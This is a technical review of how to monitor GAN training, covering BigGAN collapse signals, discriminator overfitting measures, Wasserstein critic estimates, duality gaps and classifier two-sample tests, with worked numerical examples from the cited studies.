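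The loss jumped when training collapsed, too late to save the run, so Brock and colleagues looked for an earlier warning in many statistics of the weights, gradients and losses. The most informative were the top three singular values of each weight matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches its input along particular directions. In most of the generator's layers the largest value remained stable, but in a few, typically the first layer, it grew throughout training and exploded at the collapse. This signal had no fixed threshold, so it could be used to detect a collapse but not to predict its timing.

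They also checked whether the growing singular values caused the collapse. Clamping the values stopped the growth, but the runs still collapsed, so the growth is at least not the only cause. They then resumed training from checkpoints saved 10,000 or 20,000 updates before a collapse, changing one thing at a time.

| Change before the collapse | Result |
|---|---|
| Higher learning rate for either network or both | Immediate collapse |
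| Lower learning rate for the discriminator only | Immediate collapse |
| Lower learning rate for the generator only | Collapse delayed, sometimes by over 100,000 updates, but quality stopped improving or slowly fell |
| Generator frozen | Discriminator stable, its loss falling slowly toward zero |
| Discriminator frozen | Generator collapsed at once, and the discriminator's loss rose above 300, from a normal range of 0 to 3 |

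The frozen-discriminator result suggests that a spike may occur when the generator moves to images that the discriminator scores wrongly and the discriminator doesn't correct its scores fast enough. However, giving the discriminator more updates per generator update either had no effect or only delayed the collapse, with the same loss of quality as slowing the generator.

Hashemi, Hartmann and colleagues (2023) also found singular values useful in *PE-GAN*, where they trained GANs to imitate background noise in a pixel detector at Belle II, a particle physics experiment. FID relies on a classifier trained on ordinary photographs, so it didn't suit their images, and they monitored training by inspecting samples and tracking singular values. The generator's largest singular values exploded at mode collapse or when the discriminator overfitted. The discriminator's largest singular values dropped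 suddenly, whereas in BigGAN they jumped, so a sudden change in either direction is worth checking. The first large drop came around update 25,000, and the images then gradually turned into nonsense.

Hashemi and colleagues also attribute a discriminator loss that stays near zero to collapse. They wrongly describe this as agreeing with the BigGAN results, in which the loss was near zero before the collapse.

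### Discriminator overfitting

A discriminator can reach a loss near zero by memorizing the training images. Brock and colleagues tested for this by running discriminators from uncollapsed models on the ImageNet training and validation sets. The discriminators classified more than 98% of the training images correctly, but only 50 to 55% of the validation images, which is no better than guessing. Brock and colleagues found the same result with every regularization method they tried.

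Brock and colleagues did not consider this memorization a defect because, they argued, the discriminator is meant to give the generator a useful learning signal, not to generalize. BigGAN's samples were good, and they visibly differed from the most similar training images. Memorization does more harm when there is less training data.

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, trained StyleGAN2 on subsets of a set of 70,000 face photographs. Every run started the same way, with FID falling, but FID later began to rise, and it did so earlier with fewer images. The distributions of the discriminator's raw scores for real and generated images overlapped at first and then drifted apart, and FID began to rise at about the point where most of the overlap had gone. Meanwhile, the discriminator began to score held-out real images like generated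 ones.

They turned these observations into two measures, both near 0 when there is no overfitting and 1 when it is complete:

$$r_v=\frac{\bar{s}_{\text{train}}-\bar{s}_{\text{held-out}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{train}}-\bar{s}_{\text{gen}}},\qquad r_t=\overline{\operatorname{sign}(s_{\text{train}})}.$$

Here $s$ is the raw score, and a bar marks an average over four consecutive batches, or 256 images. Suppose training images score 2 on average and generated images score −2. If held-out real images average 1.8, then $r_v$ is 0.05, and the discriminator has learned something general about real images. If they average −1, then $r_v$ is 0.75, and the discriminator mostly recognizes the images it trained on, though its loss could be the same as in the first case.

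The measure $r_t$ needs no held-out images, which helps when images are scarce. It is the share of training images with a positive score minus the share with a negative one, so a value of 0.6 means that 80% are positive. It would be the same in both examples above, so a high $r_t$ can come from memorization or from a generator whose images are still easy to detect, and only $r_v$ separates the two. $r_t$ is also useful only if a score of 0 means "undecided", as it does with the cross-entropy loss. With the relativistic pairing loss, only differences between scores matter, so the sign of a single score means little.

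The researchers used $r_t$ to control adaptive discriminator augmentation, a method that randomly flips, rotates, shifts or recolors the real and generated images that the discriminator receives. Each transformation happens with probability $p$. Every four batches, the program raises $p$ if $r_t$ is above 0.6 and lowers it if $r_t$ is below. This cut FID from 57.26 to 18.22 on 1,336 portraits from a museum's art collection, and it cut FID from 19.37 to 7.40 on about 5,000 dog photographs. When the researchers fixed the augmentation strength by hand and trained on 140,000 faces (the full set plus mirror images), every kind of augmentation made the results worse. Making the discriminator smaller was generally harmful and did not prevent overfitting.

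Acting on these signals improved the samples, which shows that they track a real problem. *Deceive D* (2021) uses the same kind of measure to adjust a different remedy, which sometimes passes generated images to the discriminator as real ones. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) still presents $r_v$ and $r_t$ as the way to quantify overfitting.

Gradient norms are another check. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which the discriminator's gradient norms on real and generated images diverged as overfitting began. In their own GAN, which used both R1 and R2, the two norms stayed roughly equal even early in training.

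Memorization may also contribute to the collapses in BigGAN, though the evidence is mixed. BigGAN models stayed stable for many hundreds of thousands of updates when trained on 292 million photographs, over a hundred times the size of ImageNet. But two changes that limit memorization, using a smaller discriminator and adding dropout (randomly disabling parts of a network during training), made the results on ImageNet worse.

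### The cost of stability

In BigGAN, the best models came from runs that later collapsed, so smooth loss curves are not a sign of quality. When Brock and colleagues added the R1 penalty at its default strength of 10, training no longer collapsed, but the inception score, where higher is better, fell by 45%. At a strength of 1, the lowest that prevented sudden collapse, the score was still 20% lower than without the penalty.

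Similarly, one run with dropout in the discriminator never collapsed, but its inception score peaked at 70, compared with about 99 for the unpenalized model just before it collapsed. The team concluded that it was better to let a run collapse late in training and keep a checkpoint from before the collapse.

That trade-off applies to BigGAN's 2018 setup. Huang and colleagues' 2025 simplified GAN uses both penalties and has a better FID on faces than StyleGAN2. Their Stacked MNIST experiment separates stability from quality more clearly, because the missing kinds of image can be counted. It used small networks without normalization layers, and a pretrained digit classifier identified the kind of each generated image.

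| Loss and penalty | Training | Kinds covered | KL divergence from an even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, R1 only | Diverged early | – | – |
| Relativistic pairing, R1 only | Diverged early | – | – |
| Classic, R1 and R2 | Stable | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic pairing, R1 and R2 | Stable | 1,000 | 0.078 |

The plot of the generator's loss clearly shows the two training divergences, so here the curve is a useful warning. The classic GAN with both penalties shows no such divergence, yet its generator never makes 307 of the 1,000 kinds. It also makes the other 693 unevenly. Making them equally often would give a KL divergence of 0.367, but the actual value is 0.927, which is what a generator would get if it made only about 396 kinds equally often.

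### Loss ranges as a stopping rule

In *Early Stopping Criteria for Training Generative Adversarial Networks in Biomedical Imaging*, Saad, Rehmani and O'Reilly (2024) tried to use loss values to decide when to stop training. They trained a DCGAN on 2,893 chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients at three constant learning rates, and matched ranges of the loss to three kinds of failure.

In one run, the discriminator's loss approached zero while the generator's rose from 0 to 5 by epoch 450 and then to 70 by epoch 1,000. The first stage was labeled mode collapse and the second instability. In another run, sharp jumps in the first 250 epochs were also labeled mode collapse, and later oscillation between 0.6 and 0.75 was labeled non-convergence. In the third run, both losses were nearly flat throughout, with the discriminator's at 0.6 to 0.625 and the generator's at 0.775 to 0.8. This run was labeled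 unstable because neither loss improved.

The labels are hard to apply elsewhere. The flat run's values are consistent only if the program averages the discriminator's two loss terms, which puts both losses near the no-skill value of 0.693. When Saad and colleagues lowered the starting learning rate to 0.0001 and adjusted it during training, the losses were flat again, near 0.5 and 1, but they called this run stable. The shape of the curves therefore doesn't distinguish the two runs. They write that identifying failures from loss values is inconsistent, and that the results can depend on the type of loss, the images, the architecture, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of epochs.

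They therefore combined the losses with two measurements of the images. Every 50 epochs, if the losses are flat, the program computes FID and the average similarity between pairs of generated images, where lower similarity means more variety. Training stops after 200 epochs without improvement or 200 epochs of a suspicious loss pattern.

The DCGAN had its best image scores at epoch 350, and training stopped at epoch 550, after 10 hours instead of 19. A larger model, MSG-GAN, had its best scores at epoch 500 and stopped at epoch 700, after 126 hours instead of 181. MSG-GAN trains with a relativistic version of the hinge loss, and its loss values had no clear relationship to either image score.

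In both models the image scores determined the best epoch, so we can learn little about the loss ranges from the time saved. The image scores are also unreliable, because each FID came from only 100 images. Karras and colleagues simulated a generator that reproduces its training images exactly, and found that FID's built-in bias starts to dominate the score when there are 2,000 or fewer training images. The X-ray study covers only one dataset, and tests of the rule on others are planned.

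## Does the Wasserstein loss give a curve that tracks quality?

Within a single run it often does, although the number on the curve is usually far from the distance it is named after.

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to move one distribution onto another. Moving a share of the probability costs that share times the distance it travels:

$$W(p_{\text{data}},p_{\text{gen}})=\min_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\lVert x-y\rVert.$$

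Here $\gamma$ is a plan that pairs real points $x$ with generated points $y$ and covers both distributions completely. For images, $\lVert x-y\rVert$ is the pixel-by-pixel distance.

Suppose all the real data sit at the point 0 and all the generated samples sit at $d$. The only possible plan moves everything by $d$, so $W=d$, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at $\log 2$ for every $d$ above 0, as it did for the parallel lines. $W$ also depends on what a collapsed generator is missing. In the earlier two-mode example, where the generator makes only A, half of the probability has to move from A to B, so $W$ is half the distance between them.

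Searching over all plans is impractical for images, so Arjovsky and colleagues use an equivalent "dual" form:

$$W(p_{\text{data}},p_{\text{gen}})=\max_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{gen}}}[f(x)].$$

The maximum is over all functions $f$ whose slope stays between $-1$ and $1$. In the example, $f(x)=-x$ gives the real point a score of $0$ and the generated point a score of $-d$, a difference of $d$. No allowed function gives a larger difference, because the points are only $d$ apart.

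The critic serves as $f$. Its loss is the average generated score minus the average real score, so a well-trained critic has a negative loss that rises toward 0 as the distance shrinks. Many papers plot the negated loss, which should fall instead. Below, "the estimate" means this negated loss.

*Using Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for the Design of Monte Carlo Simulations* (2019) points out that the maximum of the critic's objective limits how much the average of any bounded-slope function can differ between the real and generated distributions. This holds only for the true maximum, and a weak critic that falls short of it can give a small estimate even when the generator is bad.

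### Why the critic gets several updates

In the point example, let the critic be $f(x)=wx$ with $w$ between −1 and 1. The estimate is $-wd$, which equals the distance $d$ only at $w=-1$. If the critic has reached only $w=-0.2$ when the generator is at 5, the estimate is 1. If it has reached $w=-1$ by the time the generator is at 2, the estimate has doubled to 2 even though the generator is closer.

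Arjovsky and colleagues therefore update the critic five times for each generator update. Each generator update changes the samples only slightly, so the critic starts each round close to its best and may need only a few updates to catch up. With the cross-entropy loss, training the discriminator this much can leave the generator without a usable gradient. The slope limit prevents this, because a critic at its best still slopes from the generated samples toward the real ones.

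"Wasserstein GAN" limits the slope by clamping every critic weight to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update, a method described there as terrible. Clamping keeps the slope below some unknown constant $K$, so the maximum becomes $K$ times $W$. The maximum also depends on the clamp limit. In a four-layer critic with rectified-linear units and no bias terms or normalization, doubling the limit multiplies every possible output, and therefore the best estimate, by $2^4 = 16$.

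### The bedroom curves

Arjovsky and colleagues plotted the estimate for three pairs of networks on the same bedroom photographs as their standard GANs.

| Generator | Critic | Estimate | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Convolutional | Fell steadily | Improved |
| Convolutional | Convolutional | Fell quickly | Improved |
| Fully connected | Fully connected, high learning rates | Flat | Did not improve |

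The standard GAN's curves in the same paper showed no such match. The estimate also made training failures visible. With momentum-based optimizers such as Adam, the critic's loss sometimes blew up as the samples got worse.

The evidence is as thin as it was for the standard GAN's curves, with one smoothed curve per pair of networks. "Wasserstein GAN" adds that its authors had used the loss repeatedly to check their experiments without failure, but it gives no count. It explicitly does not offer the loss as a way to evaluate generative models. The loss has an unknown scale that depends on the critic's architecture, so models with different critics are hard to compare, and a critic of limited size may be far from the true maximum.

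### The gradient penalty

Weight clamping also harms training. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that it pushes weights to the two ends of the allowed range and produces overly simple critics. They replaced it with a penalty on the slope:

$$L_{\text{critic}}=\mathbb{E}[D(x_{\text{gen}})]-\mathbb{E}[D(x_{\text{real}})]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\lVert\nabla D(\hat x)\rVert-1)^2\big],\qquad \lambda=10.$$

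Each $\hat x$ is a random point on the line between a real and a generated sample. The target is 1 because the best critic has a slope of 1 along the lines that join optimally paired points. On bedroom photographs, the estimate fell and leveled off, as it had with clamping.

A target slope of 1 seems to remove the unknown scale, but the penalty only discourages other slopes. In the point example, a critic with slope $k$ gains $kd$ and pays $\lambda(k-1)^2$. The best slope is $k=1+d/(2\lambda)$, and the estimate is

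$$kd=d+\frac{d^2}{2\lambda}.$$

| True distance | Estimate, λ = 1 | Estimate, λ = 10 | Estimate, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 15 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 6.25 | 5.13 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 1.005 |

Within each column, the estimate falls whenever the true distance does, but the order can reverse across columns. A generator at distance 5 gets 17.5 with $\lambda=1$, while a worse one at distance 10 gets 15 with $\lambda=10$. Milne (2021) proves the general version of this result in *Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport*, showing that the penalized objective solves a different problem, in which moving probability costs more where a lot of it travels along the same route.

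The logged value also depends on whether it includes the penalty. At a true distance of 10 with $\lambda=10$, the estimate is 15 without the penalty and 12.5 with it subtracted. In *On the Use of WGANs for Super-Resolution in Dark-Matter Simulations*, Brennan, Balu and colleagues (2025) add the penalty only at every sixteenth critic update, so a log of the total loss would mix values with and without the penalty.

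### Overfitting on 1,000 digits

Gulrajani and colleagues trained large Wasserstein GANs without regularization on only 1,000 handwritten digits. They estimated the Wasserstein distance twice, using the training digits and then held-out digits as the real samples. The two curves diverged whether the critic was trained with weight clamping or a gradient penalty. With the penalty, the training estimate gradually rose while the held-out estimate fell. The researchers concluded that the critic had overfitted and that the loss could no longer be expected to correlate with sample quality.

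The falling held-out curve doesn't show that the generator is improving either. Suppose a critic that has memorized its training digits gives them an average score of 5, held-out digits 1 and generated digits 0. The training estimate is then 5 and the held-out estimate is 1. If the critic memorizes more and the average score for held-out digits drops to 0.2, the held-out estimate also falls to 0.2, even though the generator hasn't changed. The gap between the curves is the useful signal, as in the overfitting measure $r_v$, and it requires only one extra batch of held-out images per measurement.

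Overfitting is another problem with the advice to train the critic as far as possible. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017) argues that the critic can rarely be trained to convergence, and that it would overfit the training set if it were.

### How far off the estimates are

A computer can calculate the exact Wasserstein distance between two small, fixed sets of images, so a critic's estimate can be checked against it. Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, trained small critics for 500 updates to tell apart two sets of 512 images. They compared clamping and the gradient penalty with the c-transform, which needs no slope limit. The c-transform uses the critic to score only the real samples and calculates the matching scores for the generated samples from the distances within the batch.

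In each table cell, the first number comes from a critic trained on batches of 512 images and the second from one trained on batches of 64.

| Images | True distance | Clamping | Gradient penalty | c-transform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 12.65 | 2.03 / 1.08 | 4.21 / 1.49 | 12.64 / 11.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 24.78 | 4.00 / 2.34 | 11.10 / 3.59 | 24.77 / 24.16 |
| Celebrity faces | 43.07 | 20.93 / 15.20 | 28.17 / 10.10 | 43.06 / 41.80 |

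The clamped critics' errors are unsurprising because the critics' scale is arbitrary. The penalty is supposed to keep a critic's slope near 1, but changing only the batch size still changed the penalized critics' estimate threefold on CIFAR-10. Part of the shortfall comes from short training, because neither method had fully converged after 15,000 updates in a longer CIFAR-10 test.

In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) trained penalized critics for far longer, up to 300,000 updates, on two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The true distance between the sets was 41.21. The critics' estimates, each divided by the steepest slope measured in that critic, were about ten times too small across a range of penalty strengths, batch sizes, learning rates and architectures. This division is the right correction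 for a guaranteed lower bound, but one unusually steep point is enough to shrink the result, so the raw loss was not necessarily ten times too small. In a two-dimensional test with eight clusters, where accurate estimation should be easy, the true distance at the end of training was still 6.92 times the corrected loss.

### Why better estimates gave blurrier faces

Estimating the Wasserstein distance more accurately did not improve the images. Mallasto and colleagues trained generators on celebrity faces and found that the c-transform closely tracked the true distance between batches but produced blurry faces that looked like averages of many people. The gradient penalty gave the best images, although it estimated the distance poorly. Stanczuk and colleagues got the same result with a larger, StyleGAN-based network.

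One reason the loss can fail to track quality is that training compares small batches, and the distance between two batches differs from the distance between the distributions they came from. In 20 dimensions, two random points from a standard bell curve are typically about 6.3 apart, while each is only about 4.5 from the center. Pairing up the points in two batches reduces the 6.3, but not below 4.5 unless the batches are enormous. A generator that always outputs the average can therefore get a smaller batch distance than a perfect generator. Stanczuk and colleagues found this with real faces: a batch that repeated the average face had a distance of 47.91 from batches of real faces, a batch of cluster centers had 39.44, and another batch of real faces had a larger distance than either.

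Larger batches barely reduce the error, which shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ samples in $d$ dimensions. Halving it in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as many samples. Stanczuk and colleagues extrapolated that reducing it to 0.1 would take more than $10^{20}$ samples.

They also suspect a deeper cause, that pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two pictures look. Two photographs of the same person in different light can be far apart in pixels. In one test they dropped the critic and directly calculated a smoothed version of the distance, which needs far fewer samples. The faces were still blurry and lacked variety, which supports their suspicion, though they present it as a conjecture. An accurate curve of the pixel-based batch distance would therefore be a worse guide to image quality than it sounds, since it would rank a generator of average faces above a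 perfect one.

### How the curve can still follow progress

As with other GAN losses, the generator uses only the critic's slope at the generated samples, not the value of the loss. *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* (Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev, 2022) tested slope and value separately, using pairs of distributions built so that the true distance and best slopes could be calculated. The paper concluded that none of the usual critic methods measured the distance reliably. On the image pairs, however, the gradient penalty produced slopes with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the correct ones, where 1 means the same direction. The tests used fixed distributions rather than actual GAN training, but they explain how a generator can improve while the loss is numerically wrong.

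The curve reliably falls with the true distance only if the estimate stays a roughly constant fraction of that distance. For example, if the distance falls from 40 to 24 while the estimate goes from a tenth of the distance to a fifth, the curve rises from 4 to 4.8. Keeping the settings fixed makes a steady ratio more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In Mallasto and colleagues' table, every method put the three image collections in the right order, although the ratios to the true distance varied widely. In one of their GAN runs with a simple critic, the estimate fluctuated strongly while the true distance between batches fell consistently, so the smoothed trend is more informative than any single value.

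Results from actual runs are mixed. *GAN-Diff* (2026) trains a penalized Wasserstein GAN on celebrity faces, and the critic's loss rose from −23.99 to −4.71 over 50 epochs. The paper interprets this as smooth convergence, which is a reasonable reading of one run. Its check for mode collapse is much weaker. It tests whether pixel values vary by more than a tiny threshold, and a generator that drew the same face repeatedly could pass.

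In other runs, the loss failed to track quality. When Stanczuk and colleagues trained on faces, the penalized loss did not decrease as the samples improved. They attribute this to the loss measuring the generator against its current critic. In *A Generative Deep Learning and Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Heat Transfer*, the critic's loss stayed near −2.5, but the generated images looked best between roughly epochs 125 and 155. In a simulation of particle air showers, described in a later section, the samples kept changing after the critic's loss had settled.

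Using the loss curve to decide when to stop training may also improve the model little. *Coherent Load Profile Synthesis with Conditional Diffusion* (2025) compares versions of a Wasserstein GAN trained on electricity-use profiles for 100 epochs, for 200 epochs, and until the losses looked favorable. The last version was slightly better, but the differences were minimal.

The curve can also settle while the samples still have a flaw that the critic does not penalize. Brennan and colleagues trained a generator to add fine detail to coarse simulations of dark matter. The results matched real high-resolution simulations on standard statistics, such as how many clumps of each mass formed, but the clumps were smeared and too elongated. The smearing was too fine to show up in the density maps that the critic received, which might explain why it persisted. But sharper maps did not remove it, so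 the cause remains uncertain.

### What the loss can compare

The loss can be compared between steps of one run if the critic's architecture, the penalty, the batch size and the number of critic updates stay the same. The trend is meaningful only after the critic has caught up with the generator and while the training and held-out estimates stay close.

The Wasserstein loss can't be used to compare architectures or penalty strengths, because both change its scale. Comparing two runs that differ only in their seed is also unreliable, because each run has its own critic. When Mallasto and colleagues retrained a penalized convolutional critic on CIFAR-10 twenty times from new initial weights, its error averaged 25.2 with a spread of 24.3. Those critics had only 500 updates, so the spread may be smaller in a full run.

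A critic's scores for individual images can also mislead. In the point example, the best critic $f(x)=-x$ gives a sample at $-d$ a higher score than the real data, which are all at 0. *Discriminating Against Unrealistic Interpolations in Generative Adversarial Networks* (Petzka, Kronvall and Sminchisescu, 2022) shows the same problem in two dimensions, where an optimal critic's highest scores fall away from the real data. In *Wasserstein GAN-Based Precipitation Downscaling with Optimal Transport for Enhancing Perceptual Realism* (2025), a trained critic's scores agreed with visual judgment of rainfall maps, but the evidence is a handful of extreme cases.

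That rainfall study scored the output of two models with the same frozen critic, which removes the problem of a changing scale. But the critic had trained against only one of the models, so the comparison was not neutral. Training a new critic in the same way against each finished generator would be fairer.

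## Can a separately trained opponent measure progress?

A separately trained opponent can measure progress if every checkpoint faces one with the same architecture, the same kind of data and the same number of updates. The method is to freeze the generator, train a discriminator against it, and record how well that discriminator separates new real images from generated ones. An ordinary loss curve instead compares the generator with whatever discriminator it had at that step. However, the score depends on how strong the opponent is, and a strong one can find a flaw in almost any generator.

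### The duality gap and the minimax loss

In *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018) apply a measure from game theory to half of the original GAN objective, $M(G,D)=\tfrac12V(D,G)$.

The minimax loss of a generator is the highest $M$ that any discriminator can reach against it. The duality gap subtracts the lowest $M$ that any generator can reach against the current discriminator:

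$$\mathrm{DG}(G,D)=\max_{D'}M(G,D')-\min_{G'}M(G',D).$$

The gap is the total the two networks could gain if each were retrained while the other stayed fixed. At an equilibrium neither can gain, so both terms equal $M(G,D)$ and the gap is 0. For example, if the generator matches the data and the discriminator always outputs 0.5, both terms are $-\log 2$.

If the networks can represent any function, the gap is at least the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). Its first term is the minimax loss with the best discriminator, which equals $\mathrm{JSD}-\log 2$. The second term, which is subtracted, is the lowest loss any generator $G'$ can reach against $D$. A generator that reproduces the data exactly has a loss equal to the average of $\tfrac12\log D(x)+\tfrac12\log(1-D(x))$ over the data. That average is at most $-\log 2$, so the minimum is too, and subtracting it from the first term leaves at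 least the JSD.

The gap also depends on the current discriminator, while the minimax loss doesn't. The earlier generator, which makes perfect samples of A and never makes B, has a minimax loss of 0.216 − 0.693 = −0.477 whatever discriminator it trained with. If that discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, the gap is 0.216, exactly the JSD. If it outputs ⅓ for A and 0.99 for B, a new generator that makes only B lowers $M$ to −2.58, and the gap is 2.10.

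### Estimating the gap

Nobody can search over all possible networks, so Grnarova and colleagues approximate the two terms. They split the data into three separate sets, one to train the GAN, one to train the opponents and one to score them, so that they never score an opponent on images it trained on.

They copy both networks at the step they want to evaluate. They then train the copied discriminator against the frozen generator for a fixed number of updates, and the copied generator against the frozen discriminator. Starting from copies saves time and should keep the estimate above zero, because both copies start at the current value of $M$, which the discriminator's training raises and the generator's training lowers. Incomplete training makes the first term too low and the second too high, so the estimate tends to be smaller than the true gap.

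The first tests used clusters of points in a plane, where it is easy to count how many clusters a generator covers. Different learning rates produced stable and unstable runs.

| Clusters in the data | Training | Estimated gap | Clusters covered | Points near a cluster, out of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, in a ring | Stable | 0.04 | 8 | 2,375 |
| 8, in a ring | Unstable | 13 | 2 | 152 |
| 20, in a spiral | Stable | 0.14 | 20 | 1,999 |
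| 20, in a spiral | Unstable | 1.22 | 1 | 1,724 |
| 25, in a grid | Stable | 0.03 | 25 | 2,370 |
| 25, in a grid | Unstable | 12.09 | 3 | 37 |

The gap can far exceed the JSD's maximum of 0.693 because a copied generator can greatly lower $M$ by moving to points that the discriminator wrongly rates as real. Within stable runs, the minimax loss correlated more strongly with the number of clusters covered (−0.93 to −0.97) than the gap did (−0.59 to −0.71).

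On the ring, ranking five pairs of learning rates by gap gave the same order with 500 opponent updates as with 2,000, and that order agreed with the number of good samples. One run's gap rose from 0.014 to 0.06 with the additional updates, so gaps measured with different numbers of updates are not comparable.

The researchers also trained a GAN on handwritten digits that only ever produced one digit. The gap leveled off, as it does in a converged run, but it stayed above zero, so they advise looking at its level as well as its trend. This advice is harder to apply to photographs, where the gap also levels off above zero for good GANs.

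### Agreement with FID

On CIFAR-10, Grnarova and colleagues compared four GANs, giving each opponent 150 updates. The last two columns show how closely each measure followed FID.

| GAN | FID | Gap | Minimax loss | Correlation of gap with FID | Correlation of minimax loss with FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating | 28.65 | 2.36 | −1.07 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| With spectral normalization | 22.25 | 0.21 | −1.31 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
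| With spectral normalization and gradient penalty | 23.46 | 0.23 | −1.30 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Wasserstein with gradient penalty | 72.23 | 4.53 | −0.20 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Both measures ranked the four models in the same order as FID, though four models are a small sample. The gap was a poor guide for the plain non-saturating GAN. The paper suggests that this GAN's discriminator may have been getting worse while its generator improved, which would raise the gap without affecting the minimax loss.

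The printed minimax losses fall below −0.693, so the experiment probably left out the factors of ½, which makes −1.386 the best possible score. A score of −1.31 then means the opponent did barely better than guessing. Fully trained discriminators usually separate such images almost perfectly, which would put the minimax loss near 0 for every model. The estimate therefore measures how much a copied discriminator can improve in 150 updates, and is far from the divergence in the theorem.

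Neither measure needs a classifier trained on photographs, which makes both useful for other kinds of data. For a GAN that generated maps of matter in the universe, the error in the maps' power spectrum had a correlation of 0.71 with the gap, 0.75 with the minimax loss and 0.34 with FID.

### When the estimate gets stuck

Sidheekh and colleagues object that the plain estimate can be near zero when the true gap is large. Gradient descent moves only where the slope is nonzero, so if training has stalled at a point where both slopes are zero, the copies start there and never move. Both terms are then equal and the estimate is 0, even if the point is not an equilibrium.

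Their example is a game with two numbers, in which $x$ is chosen to raise a payoff and $y$ to lower it. The origin is the bottom of a bowl in the payoff surface, so a small change in $y$ cannot lower the payoff, but moving $x$ in either direction would raise it. Because the slope there is zero, gradient ascent never moves $x$, and the plain estimate is 0.00.

Adding a little random noise to the copied weights before training them fixes this. At the bottom of the bowl, any noise moves $x$ onto a slope, and the estimate becomes 49.217. At the game's true equilibrium, training moves the noisy copy back, and the estimate is 0.002, compared with 0.001 without noise. For neural networks, the argument relies on a theorem that the region around a point like the bottom of the bowl from which gradient descent can't escape is very thin, so random noise rarely puts the weights there.

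On the clusters, the plain estimate settled near zero whether training converged, diverged or ended in mode collapse, while the perturbed estimate was near zero only when training converged. The perturbed estimate also distinguished diverging runs from converging ones on digits, clothing images, CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces, with several types of GAN.

Two features of these experiments weaken the evidence. First, the failures were extreme. On celebrity faces, the discriminator's learning rate was 0.5 in the diverging run and 0.0001 in the converging one. Second, the noise radius differed between runs. On CIFAR-10 and faces, it was 0.5 for diverging runs and 0.01 for converging ones. Sidheekh and colleagues tie the radius to the spread of the network's weights, but more noise raises the estimate even for a converged GAN, so the noise may explain part of the contrast. In a separate test on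 the ring that used the same radii for every run, the estimate still rose much more steeply for failed runs.

The plain estimate catches some failures, since it stayed above zero for the GAN that drew only one digit. The copies get stuck only if training has stalled. If the networks are still circling or jumping between modes, the copies have gradients to follow.

### Good generators with a large gap

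The duality gap can also be high even when a GAN is good. Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan (2021), in *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap*, trained a GAN on CIFAR-10 until its images were good, then froze the discriminator and kept training the generator. The generator's loss fell while its images got worse, so the GAN was not at an equilibrium. The duality gap counts such a drop in loss against the GAN, although here the generator achieved it by exploiting a discriminator that was no longer being updated.

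Their proximal duality gap lets the discriminator respond a little. In the second term, each candidate generator $G'$ faces a discriminator that can move away from the current one at a price:

$$V^{\lambda}(D,G')=\max_{D'}\;V(D',G')-\lambda\lVert D'-D\rVert^2.$$

The norm measures how much the discriminator's slopes at real samples change. A very large $\lambda$ prevents any change, which gives the plain gap. At $\lambda=0$ the discriminator adapts fully to every candidate generator, so the second term is constant and the gap equals the minimax loss minus the best value any generator could reach.

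With $\lambda=0.1$, the proximal gap followed FID more closely during Wasserstein GAN training. The correlation rose from 0.845 to 0.957 on digits, from 0.213 to 0.738 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.263 to 0.699 on faces. The main comparison leaves out the minimax loss, which takes less compute and is the limit the proximal gap approaches. The minimax loss is probably the better of the two terms to compute when choosing a generator, because nobody needs the discriminator afterward.

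### Classifier two-sample tests

A classifier two-sample test measures only how easy it is to tell real and generated samples apart. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) mix equal numbers of real and generated samples, label each by its origin, train a classifier on part of the mixture and compute its accuracy on the rest. If the two distributions are identical, each held-out prediction has a 0.5 chance of being correct, and the accuracy on $n$ held-out samples is approximately normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation $1/(2\sqrt n)$.

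With 2,000 held-out samples, the standard deviation is 1.1 percentage points, so an accuracy above 51.8% would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. A classifier whose true accuracy is 52% would pass that threshold only about 56% of the time. By the paper's formula, that figure rises to 99% with 10,000 held-out samples. An accuracy near 50% may therefore mean that the generator is excellent, the classifier is weak or the sample is small.

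Accuracy is easier to interpret than a GAN loss, and the classifier's scores for individual images show which generated ones are easiest to tell from real ones. *GANs for Biological Image Synthesis* (2017) computed test scores at several stages of training and found that lower scores corresponded to sharper images with fewer artifacts.

The classifier's individual outputs also provide information that its accuracy doesn't. If the classifier gives a sample probability $C$ of being real, $C/(1-C)$ estimates how common such samples are in the data relative to the generator's output. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) recommends plotting these ratios, which should all be near 1 for a good generator. In the two-mode example, the ratio would be ½ for every A and infinite for every B, which identifies B as the missing mode.

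### Critics trained on held-out data

A separately trained critic can also measure progress with a Wasserstein loss. In *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) trained a critic to tell validation images from generated ones, without passing its gradients to the generator. They used the same critic architecture and weight limit every time, which kept the unknown scale of the loss roughly constant. The critic correctly ranked three generators trained without any adversary.

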